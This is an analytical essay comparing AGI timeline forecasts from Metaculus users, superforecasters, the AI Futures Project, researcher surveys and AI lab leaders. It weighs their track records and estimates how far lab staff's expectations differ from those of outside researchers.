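Lab leaders have products to sell and academics may fear looking foolish, so people who want a neutral date for AGI often turn to forecasters outside both groups. They most often quote the users of Metaculus, a public prediction website. Superforecasters and the AI Futures Project also publish AGI forecasts. None of these forecasters is entirely neutral either, but many of them have made precise, dated predictions that anyone can check, which lab leaders seldom do.

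### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Metaculus users estimate how likely an event is to happen by various dates, and the site combines their estimates into one forecast. According to the news site The Decoder, anyone can take part, and a scoring system encourages users to update their forecasts when they learn something new.

Articles about AGI usually cite one of two Metaculus questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and the other on the first "general" one. Both require a single system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists the original tests for the "weakly general" question, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the harder "general" question.

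| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects |
| Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
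| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

Neither question measures whether AI could do anyone's job. Most of the tests are short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a month-long project. In other ways the tests are stricter than most definitions of AGI. For example, an AI that could do brilliant scientific work but couldn't control a robot would fail the harder version.

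Some conditions have little to do with ability. A model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could get every answer right and still not qualify. Labs also have little reason to teach their newest models a 1980s video game. The date could depend partly on when somebody runs the tests, although a credible statement from the developers would also settle the question. Some users probably ignore these details and forecast AGI by their own definition.

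Metaculus has separate pages for two questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The median forecast has moved both earlier and later.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
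| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was about fifty years away. Most of the move to the early 2030s had happened by the end of 2024, and for the next year and a half the forecasts mostly drifted later. Between August 2025 and June 2026, a period of less than ten months, the date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, so users expected a longer wait at the end than at the beginning. Both forecasts then moved sharply earlier, and the date for general AI came forward by more than two years between Metaculus's June and October lists.

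The forecast year for the harder question was almost the same in December 2024 and October 2026, but it moved about two years in each direction between those dates. When an article compares lab staff with "forecasters", the size of the gap can therefore depend on the month in which its author visited the site.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In October, Metaculus users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036. They gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date can still be correct because Metaculus uses the date when a system was first publicly described, even if judges only later decide that it met the criteria. Some users may think that an existing model would pass if someone tested it.

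### Who these forecasters are

About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus, but they chose the question themselves. People who find AGI interesting are more likely to answer it. The scoring may add to this self-selection, because a user who expects AGI in 2028 can hope for a good score soon, while one who expects it in 2090 will probably never see the result. Lab employees can also join, so the forecasters may include members of the groups they are supposed to judge.

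Metaculus users' forecasts are also not independent of the surveys. The original text of the easier question cited two expert surveys, including one in which half of the researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. If users start from researchers' forecasts and adjust them after reading lab announcements, their median will tend to fall between the forecasts of lab staff and other researchers, regardless of which group is right.

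LEAP's superforecasters earned that title through accurate forecasts on other topics, such as elections and wars, so interest in AI had less to do with their recruitment. In the panel's eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median superforecaster gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the median expert gave it the same chance by 2050. Without that assumption, both groups' 50% dates are later.

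A few weeks after that survey, Metaculus users gave a median of February 2033 for general AI, 14 years before the superforecasters' date. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap, since LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Still, these two groups of experienced forecasters are about as far apart as the lab leaders and published researchers, so citing forecasters in general can't settle the disagreement between lab leaders and researchers.

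The AI Futures Project has much shorter timelines. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

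Most of the project's forecasts have been about an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much lower bar than AGI. The authors have changed their minds several times:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved their median for full coding automation about three to five years later than in their April model, mainly because they had improved how they modelled the automation of AI research.
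- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.
- In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, a third author, gave an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030.

A larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

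Their main reason was a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but still put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%.

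These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted this condition only in August, after finding that its authors had been interpreting their forecasts differently, so part of the change since April could reflect a clearer question. The authors also used the November update to call for a pause in frontier AI development, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. If Altman's need for investors is a reason to distrust his forecasts, this advocacy is a reason for some of the same caution about theirs.

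### Superforecasters and experts on resolved questions

A group's resolved forecasts are better evidence of its accuracy than its reputation is. The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' results.

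Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
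| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but it is hard to say by how much. Multiplying the probabilities makes the experts' forecasts fit the results about 65 times as well as the superforecasters', but that assumes the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who underestimated that would have been wrong about everything in the table, which makes the results closer to one surprise than four. The two groups' average probabilities differ by a factor of only 2.5.

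Despite the experts' advantage on AI, they and the superforecasters had almost identical scores across the resolved questions in the experts' fields, partly because both were too optimistic about other technologies. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts who expect rapid progress in every field will be more accurate in the fields where it happens, so their AI results could reflect general optimism as well as knowledge.

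An earlier contest produced a similar ranking. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, and that some results fell at the far edge of what they had thought possible. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities came closest to how often things happened. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

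LEAP's more recent forecasts suggest that this habit persists. In its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

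The test had only 15 problems, so this is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that when the survey began, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts had in effect predicted about two out of 15 for 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Their forecast was too low, but on such a small test, three more correct answers than predicted were enough to make a one-year forecast look five years off.

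In the eighth survey, panellists estimated the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered about 84% of the increase the experts had expected by the end of December, with more than seven months left.

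Lack of inside information doesn't fully explain this one. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February, which would have given any of them on the panel an advantage in March. But Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, so outsiders could have known that a much stronger model existed, even though they didn't know METR's result.

Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses. In 2022 their forecasts for every AI outcome in the table were well below the experts'. By spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. They also expected AGI three years sooner than the experts did.

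### Researchers' milestone dates

The AI Impacts surveys allow a direct check on published researchers' forecasts. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected many specific milestones within a decade, which has now passed. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that the outcomes would eventually show how reliable the respondents were.

In the combined forecast from 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able, by 2026, to write a high-school essay that would earn good marks. Chatbots could do this by about 2023. Researchers expected translation at the level of a fluent amateur by 2024, which was about right or slightly late. They also gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early, since the 2023 survey still listed this as a future task. Their date for truck driving, 2027, has not yet arrived.

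A 50% date isn't wrong just because the milestone arrives earlier or later. If researchers are well calibrated, about half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates and about half after. A proper test would grade every milestone in the survey by fixed rules, because picking only language tasks can make researchers look too cautious, and picking only robotics tasks can make them look too bold. Errors in both directions matter for forecasts of HLMI, which requires machines to outperform people at both kinds of task.

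The survey respondents' largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to take until about 2050 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

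If the proof holds, something very close to this milestone came 24 years early. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so a hidden mistake in the reasoning is unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous one. Because the survey was about what AI could do, a collaboration with Alpoge might not count.

### Lab leaders by the same standard

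Lab leaders have made fewer forecasts that anyone can grade, and the clearest ones were too early. In December 2024, when Musk gave his near-certain forecast for 2030, he also wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He didn't say how to measure this, but the forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models in the world in December 2025, could solve only a third of a set of hard programming problems that the best human competitors can handle. In February 2026, even Kokotajlo didn't expect AI to take over coding before about 2029.

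Amodei made a more precise prediction in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In September 2025, when the six months ended, Anthropic surveyed 30 of the employees who made the heaviest use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Their median estimate was that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, a figure the AI Futures Project uses in its model. That speedup would save a fifth of their coding time. If AI had been writing 90% of the code, they would presumably have saved more than that, even allowing for the time they spent reviewing it.

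So the forecast probably failed even at Amodei's own company, and almost certainly failed for the software industry. He was less wrong about the direction. By April 2026, the average speedup estimated by Anthropic's staff had risen to about fourfold. Such estimates tend to be too high, but a rise that steep suggests much of the change he described was real and came later than he predicted.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 can soon be checked too. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, interprets "powerful AI" as AI that can carry out virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people could, and can do the same for most remote scientific work. METR's finding of a doubled pace is far short of that, because people at Anthropic were still doing much of the work. By its own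 assessment, OpenAI has one success, having reached its "research intern" target on time.

This record is short, and it probably makes leaders look like worse forecasters than they are. Vague forecasts can't be counted as failures, so the failures journalists remember are the bold ones.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* includes specific numbers so that people can check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares those numbers with what happened. It gives each measure a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

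| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They thought most of its descriptions of 2025 had held up, such as AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but struggled to find regular users. By August 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, its automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The scenario also has China's government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened, and they acknowledged this as a clear miss.

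Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they also published the results that more lenient scoring methods would have given. They reported a February result of about 65%, based on averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have raised it to 75%, and using the median would have raised it to 84%. Another result depends on whether it is compared with their original model or with the curve they published, which contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

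Other people who forecast AI progress for 2025 also overestimated some measures and underestimated others. Respondents to a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

The METR report then surprised Lifland and colleagues in the opposite direction, by implying faster progress than they had forecast. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times for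 the year.

If METR's estimate is right, the original scenario was slightly too slow on this measure and its authors' August model was much too slow, although they had found the scenario too fast overall. But the estimate has a wide range, and the true value can't be looked up like a benchmark score or a company's revenue. At the bottom of the range, 1.3 times, Greenblatt's forecast would have been about right.

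### From near-term accuracy to AGI dates

Lab leaders' short-range forecasts of AI replacing human work have mostly come true late or not at all, while experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. Both errors would be expected if models improve quickly on tests but take longer to become useful in practice. That pattern is compatible with AGI in 2030 or 2060, so it doesn't follow that AGI will arrive halfway between the two groups' dates.

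A person could predict every benchmark correctly and still be decades out on AGI, because someone has to decide which score would amount to AGI. Suppose two forecasters agree that METR's time horizon will keep doubling every four months, but one thinks an automated coder needs to manage tasks of 160 hours and the other 20,000 hours. The second threshold is about seven doublings higher, so it would be reached about 28 months later. If doubling took a year, the difference would be about seven years. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that *any* finite horizon would be enough, and in August it gave more weight to other methods partly for that reason.

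The tournament results also give little reason to trust the best short-range forecasters about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. The accurate forecasters didn't mostly agree with each other about the long term, so outsiders have no shared view to give extra weight. This finding concerns risks, but the same problem could easily apply to AGI dates.

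Individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The gain in accuracy favours group forecasts over any one person's date for AGI, whether that person is a chief executive or a professor.

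None of these comparisons gives a score for lab staff, who may have been more accurate than other experts or may have shared their own leaders' optimism. LEAP could begin to find out by separately scoring the few respondents who work at leading labs as more questions resolve.

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been better by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' forecast will have been better by a factor of only about 1.09, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the experts gave it 91%.

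## How large the gap is, and what its size implies

Existing forecasts allow a rough estimate of the gap between when lab staff and other researchers expect AGI, but nobody can yet tell from track records which group is more accurate. The table lists the comparisons by how many conditions of a fair comparison they meet, from fewest to most.

| Who is compared | Their 50% years | Gap | Same event | Same form | Same date | Same sampling |
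|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders and published researchers, FAOL (2024–25) | 2027 and 2098 | 71 years | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lab leaders and published researchers, HLMI (2024–25) | 2027 and 2042 | 15 years | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same, with the researchers' date adjusted for question form | 2027 and 2037 | 10 years | No | Roughly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI staff and published researchers (2019–20) | 2035 and 2060 | 25 years, or 11 if adjusted for form | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
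| AGI conference attendees and most-cited AI authors (2012–13) | 2040 and 2050 | 10 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human-level-AI conference attendees and mainstream attendees (2018) | – | Wait about half as long | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Industry employees and other experts, LEAP (2025) | – | None detected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The table treats each leader's date as the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely, although most of them gave no probability. Only the OpenAI row has a date from lab staff. The two conference rows cover people who chose to work on general AI before it became an industry. The table has no row for Bay Area residents because nobody seems to have surveyed them.

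Percentage differences in expected waits are easier to compare across surveys than gaps in years, because researchers expected to wait 45 years for HLMI in 2016 but only 18 in December 2024. The wait was about 27% shorter for the AGI conference attendees of 2012–13, 40% shorter for OpenAI's staff after the adjustment for form, and 50% shorter for the human-level-AI attendees of 2018. On an 18-year wait, these percentages give gaps of about five, seven and nine years. If lab staff in December 2024 resembled those groups, they would have given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2033 and 2037.

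LEAP found no difference, but that hardly lowers this estimate, because a null result is almost as likely with a seven-year gap as with none. If staff at the five leading companies expected AGI seven years sooner than everyone else on the panel, a test comparing the industry and computer science groups on a typical timeline question would find a significant difference about 11% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no gap.

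Seven years is a reasonable working estimate for the gap between lab staff and other researchers, but it comes from earlier groups that may not resemble today's staff. The true gap could be close to zero or well above ten years.

### How a combined forecast hides a gap

The large surveys of researchers can't narrow this range, as a hypothetical survey shows. Suppose 1,000 people each give the year by which they think HLMI is 50% likely. Fifty of them (5%) are lab staff, who all say 2030. The other 950 give years centred on 2045, with a standard deviation of 15 years.

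The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest, which here is the 500th. The 50 lab staff all come before that point, so the other 450 answers come from the other researchers and make up 47.4% of that group. On a bell curve, 47.4% of answers fall below a point about 0.07 standard deviations before the centre, which here means one year before the other researchers' median. The combined median is therefore 2044, although the two groups are 15 years apart.

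The median would still be 2044 if the lab staff had all said 2027 or all said 2040, because it depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. If their share tripled to 15%, the median would move to about 2042, only three years earlier than the other researchers' date.

If the survey recorded respondents' employers, 50 lab staff would be enough to measure the gap to within about four years, even if their answers varied as much as the other respondents' did.

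### What a lead of months can justify

Lab staff may expect AGI sooner because early access to models gives them more information. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than company leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years". Whether early access could justify a seven-year gap depends on how early staff get it.

The known leads are measured in months. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (August 2025) pointed to an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but would not be released for months. They argued that labs were increasingly holding back systems well ahead of their public ones.

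Staff also know how their company built a model, which may not be public even after the model is released. The speed at which competitors catch up roughly indicates how long such knowledge stays valuable. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Some developers may catch up by training on a closed model's answers, without learning how the lab built it. Still, few of a lab's technical advantages seem to last much more than a year.

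An employee with a six-month lead knows roughly what an attentive outsider will know six months later, so the rate at which outsiders revise their forecasts can be used to convert months of access into years of timeline. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, published researchers moved their HLMI date five years earlier in 14 months, or about two years per six months. The date moved about five years per six months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned the release of ChatGPT, and barely moved between 2016 and 2022.

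Six months of early access would therefore justify a gap of about two years at the recent pace, or five years in an exceptional period. At the recent pace, justifying a seven-year gap would take about 20 months of access, and justifying the 15-year gap between leaders and researchers would take three and a half years.

Even these conversions may be generous, because early access mostly reveals next year's results, and people with very different timelines often agree about those. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasting survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, with a slight but not statistically significant advantage for those with longer timelines. If both groups can foresee the next year equally well, seeing its results early shouldn't make their timelines differ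 much.

A small amount of evidence can sometimes move a forecast a long way. Suppose AGI will arrive around 2031 if current methods are enough, give or take three years, and around 2060 if they aren't, give or take twelve. A researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough will give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2048. A colleague who puts that chance at 60% will give a date of about 2034. A difference of only 20 percentage points about the methods thus leads to a 14-year difference in their forecasts. One surprising training run might well change a researcher's estimate by 20 points.

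This reply shows how private information could produce a seven-year gap, but it doesn't easily explain why lab staff disagree with one another. If staff had seen evidence that nearly settled whether current methods are enough, those with the same access should mostly agree, and Sarma and colleagues found that they often don't. The evidence would also have to be new each year, since outsiders eventually see the old results.

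Private information could become more important if labs withhold models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view in interviews on whether this would happen, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Twelve participants mentioned the advantage of not helping competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. Ten saw financial pressure to release. One start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assume, because labs must raise billions of dollars every year and show investors growing revenue.

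A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long as the public model can. If that length doubled every two months, the model could handle tasks eight times as long.

### What hiring and pay can produce

The rival explanation is that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work at a lab. Toby Walsh made a similar point about an earlier generation of AGI researchers in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

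Even a modest tendency for researchers with short timelines to be keener on joining labs can produce a large gap. Suppose the years by which researchers give AGI a 50% chance have a standard deviation of 15 years, and the labs hire the tenth of researchers who are keenest to join. If keenness follows a bell curve, that tenth is on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If keenness also has a correlation of 0.3 with expecting AGI sooner, the people hired will expect AGI 0.3 × 1.75 × 15, or about eight years, sooner than the average researcher. With a correlation this weak, many researchers who expect AGI late would still join, and many who expect it soon would stay away.

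So selection could produce the whole seven-year gap even if no one at a lab had seen anything secret. Forecasters outside the labs show how much interest in AI can matter. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. In 2023, a team called Samotsvety, whose members had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains some of the difference. But Samotsvety was known for forecasting, and its members evidently didn't need to work at a lab to predict an early date.

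Pay could widen the gap after people join. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe AGI will come soon, and those who stop believing this have a reason to leave. It is hard to say how strong these effects are, because many employees could earn high salaries elsewhere.

The best reply to the selection argument is that labs may have selected people who were right. Someone who joined a small AI company in 2018 because they expected language models to improve quickly predicted the next five years better than most professors did. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. If the people with the best judgement joined the labs, their forecasts deserve extra weight even if they have no private information.

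That reply is stronger for early employees than for recent ones. By 2025 the success of language models was common knowledge, so joining a lab no longer required unusual foresight. That year's results also show little sign that people with short timelines were still the better forecasters. And a person can be right about language models for reasons that have little bearing on how long the last obstacles to AGI will take to overcome.

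Either a weak selection effect or private evidence could produce a seven-year gap, so its size can't be used to tell which explanation is correct. Surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later would be more informative. If selection explains the gap, they should already have short timelines when they arrive. If private information explains it, they should start with the same timelines as other researchers and shorten them as they gain access to unreleased models. Pay and the influence of colleagues could also change their views during that year, so the survey would need to compare employees on secret projects with colleagues who lack access to them.

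### Disagreement inside the groups

A seven-year gap between group averages is small compared with the disagreement among individual experts. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. They treated each forecast as a range of possible outcomes, so the total variation includes both the distance between experts' central estimates and the width of each expert's range.

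In 2025, the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The different types of expert gave similar answers as groups, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same kind of job.

If lab staff gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date that was on average seven years earlier than other researchers' date, with a standard deviation of 15 years within each group, a randomly chosen lab employee would have an earlier date than a randomly chosen other researcher about 63% of the time. If individuals were also as uncertain about their own dates as LEAP's experts were about its questions, where people worked would account for less than 3% of the total variation.

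This is a good reason to report the spread of answers along with the 50% year. Of the changes Adamczewski proposed to how analysts present the AI Impacts surveys, showing the range of responses was the one he had very high confidence in. A reader who sees only "2035" and "2042" might imagine two camps, although most people in each group would give answers similar to those of many people in the other.

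### Combining the groups' forecasts

Someone who has to plan for AGI can't wait for a perfect survey and may want to give every group some weight. The simplest sound method is to choose a year and take a weighted average of the probabilities that the groups give to AGI by then.

Averaging the groups' 50% years is less reliable than averaging their probabilities. The leaders' 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2057 average to 2042, which suggests a 50% chance of AGI by that year. But the LEAP experts gave about a 25% chance by 2042, and the leaders would presumably give at least 90%. With equal weights, those probabilities average to about 58%. Averaging dates also leaves out the 20% chance the LEAP experts gave that AGI won't arrive this century.

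The example below uses 2039 because the LEAP results from the Forecasting Research Institute give an overall chance of 20% for that year. The 44% for published researchers is based on the assumption that their probability of HLMI rises two percentage points a year, reaching 50% in 2042. The 58% for lab staff comes from shifting that curve seven years earlier, and the 90% for lab leaders is a guess based on their public statements.

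| Group | Chance by 2039 | Weights of a reader who trusts outsiders | Equal weights | Weights of a reader who trusts insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Published researchers | 44% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Lab staff | 58% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Lab leaders | 90% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **Combined chance** | | **40%** | **53%** | **66%** |

For a reader who trusts outsiders, the weighted average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 44 + 0.1 × 58 + 0.1 × 90, or about 40%. Very different weights change the result by 26 percentage points, much less than the 70-point gap between the LEAP experts and the leaders. The averaging rule matters less here, since averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common alternative, would raise the equally weighted result from 53% to 56%.

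These groups were forecasting different events, so the combined figures are only illustrations. A careful reader would first choose a definition of AGI and adjust each group's probability to fit it, which would probably shrink the difference between the LEAP experts and the published researchers.

Shifting weight between two groups changes the combined chance more when their estimates are further apart. Moving ten points of weight from the LEAP experts to the leaders raises the combined chance by seven points, while moving ten points from published researchers to lab staff raises it by only 1.4. How much to trust the leaders therefore matters most, and their 90% is also the least certain figure in the table.

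How much weight to give lab staff and published researchers depends on why their forecasts differ. If lab staff know everything that other researchers know and more, a reader should use the staff's 58% chance of AGI by 2039 and ignore the other researchers' 44%. If the gap comes entirely from selection, lab staff deserve no more weight than their share of the field. With a share of 10%, the combined chance would be about 45%. The explanation for the gap therefore changes the estimate by at most 13 percentage points, and a reader who finds both explanations equally likely would settle on about 52%.

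Whether a 13-point difference matters depends on the decision. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, and argues that a lack of consensus is no reason to carry on as normal. Sarma and colleagues add that people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. A government that would prepare for AGI at a 20% chance by 2039 should start however it weights the groups, since every group in the table gives at least that figure. An investor who would act only above 50% would have to decide which groups to believe.
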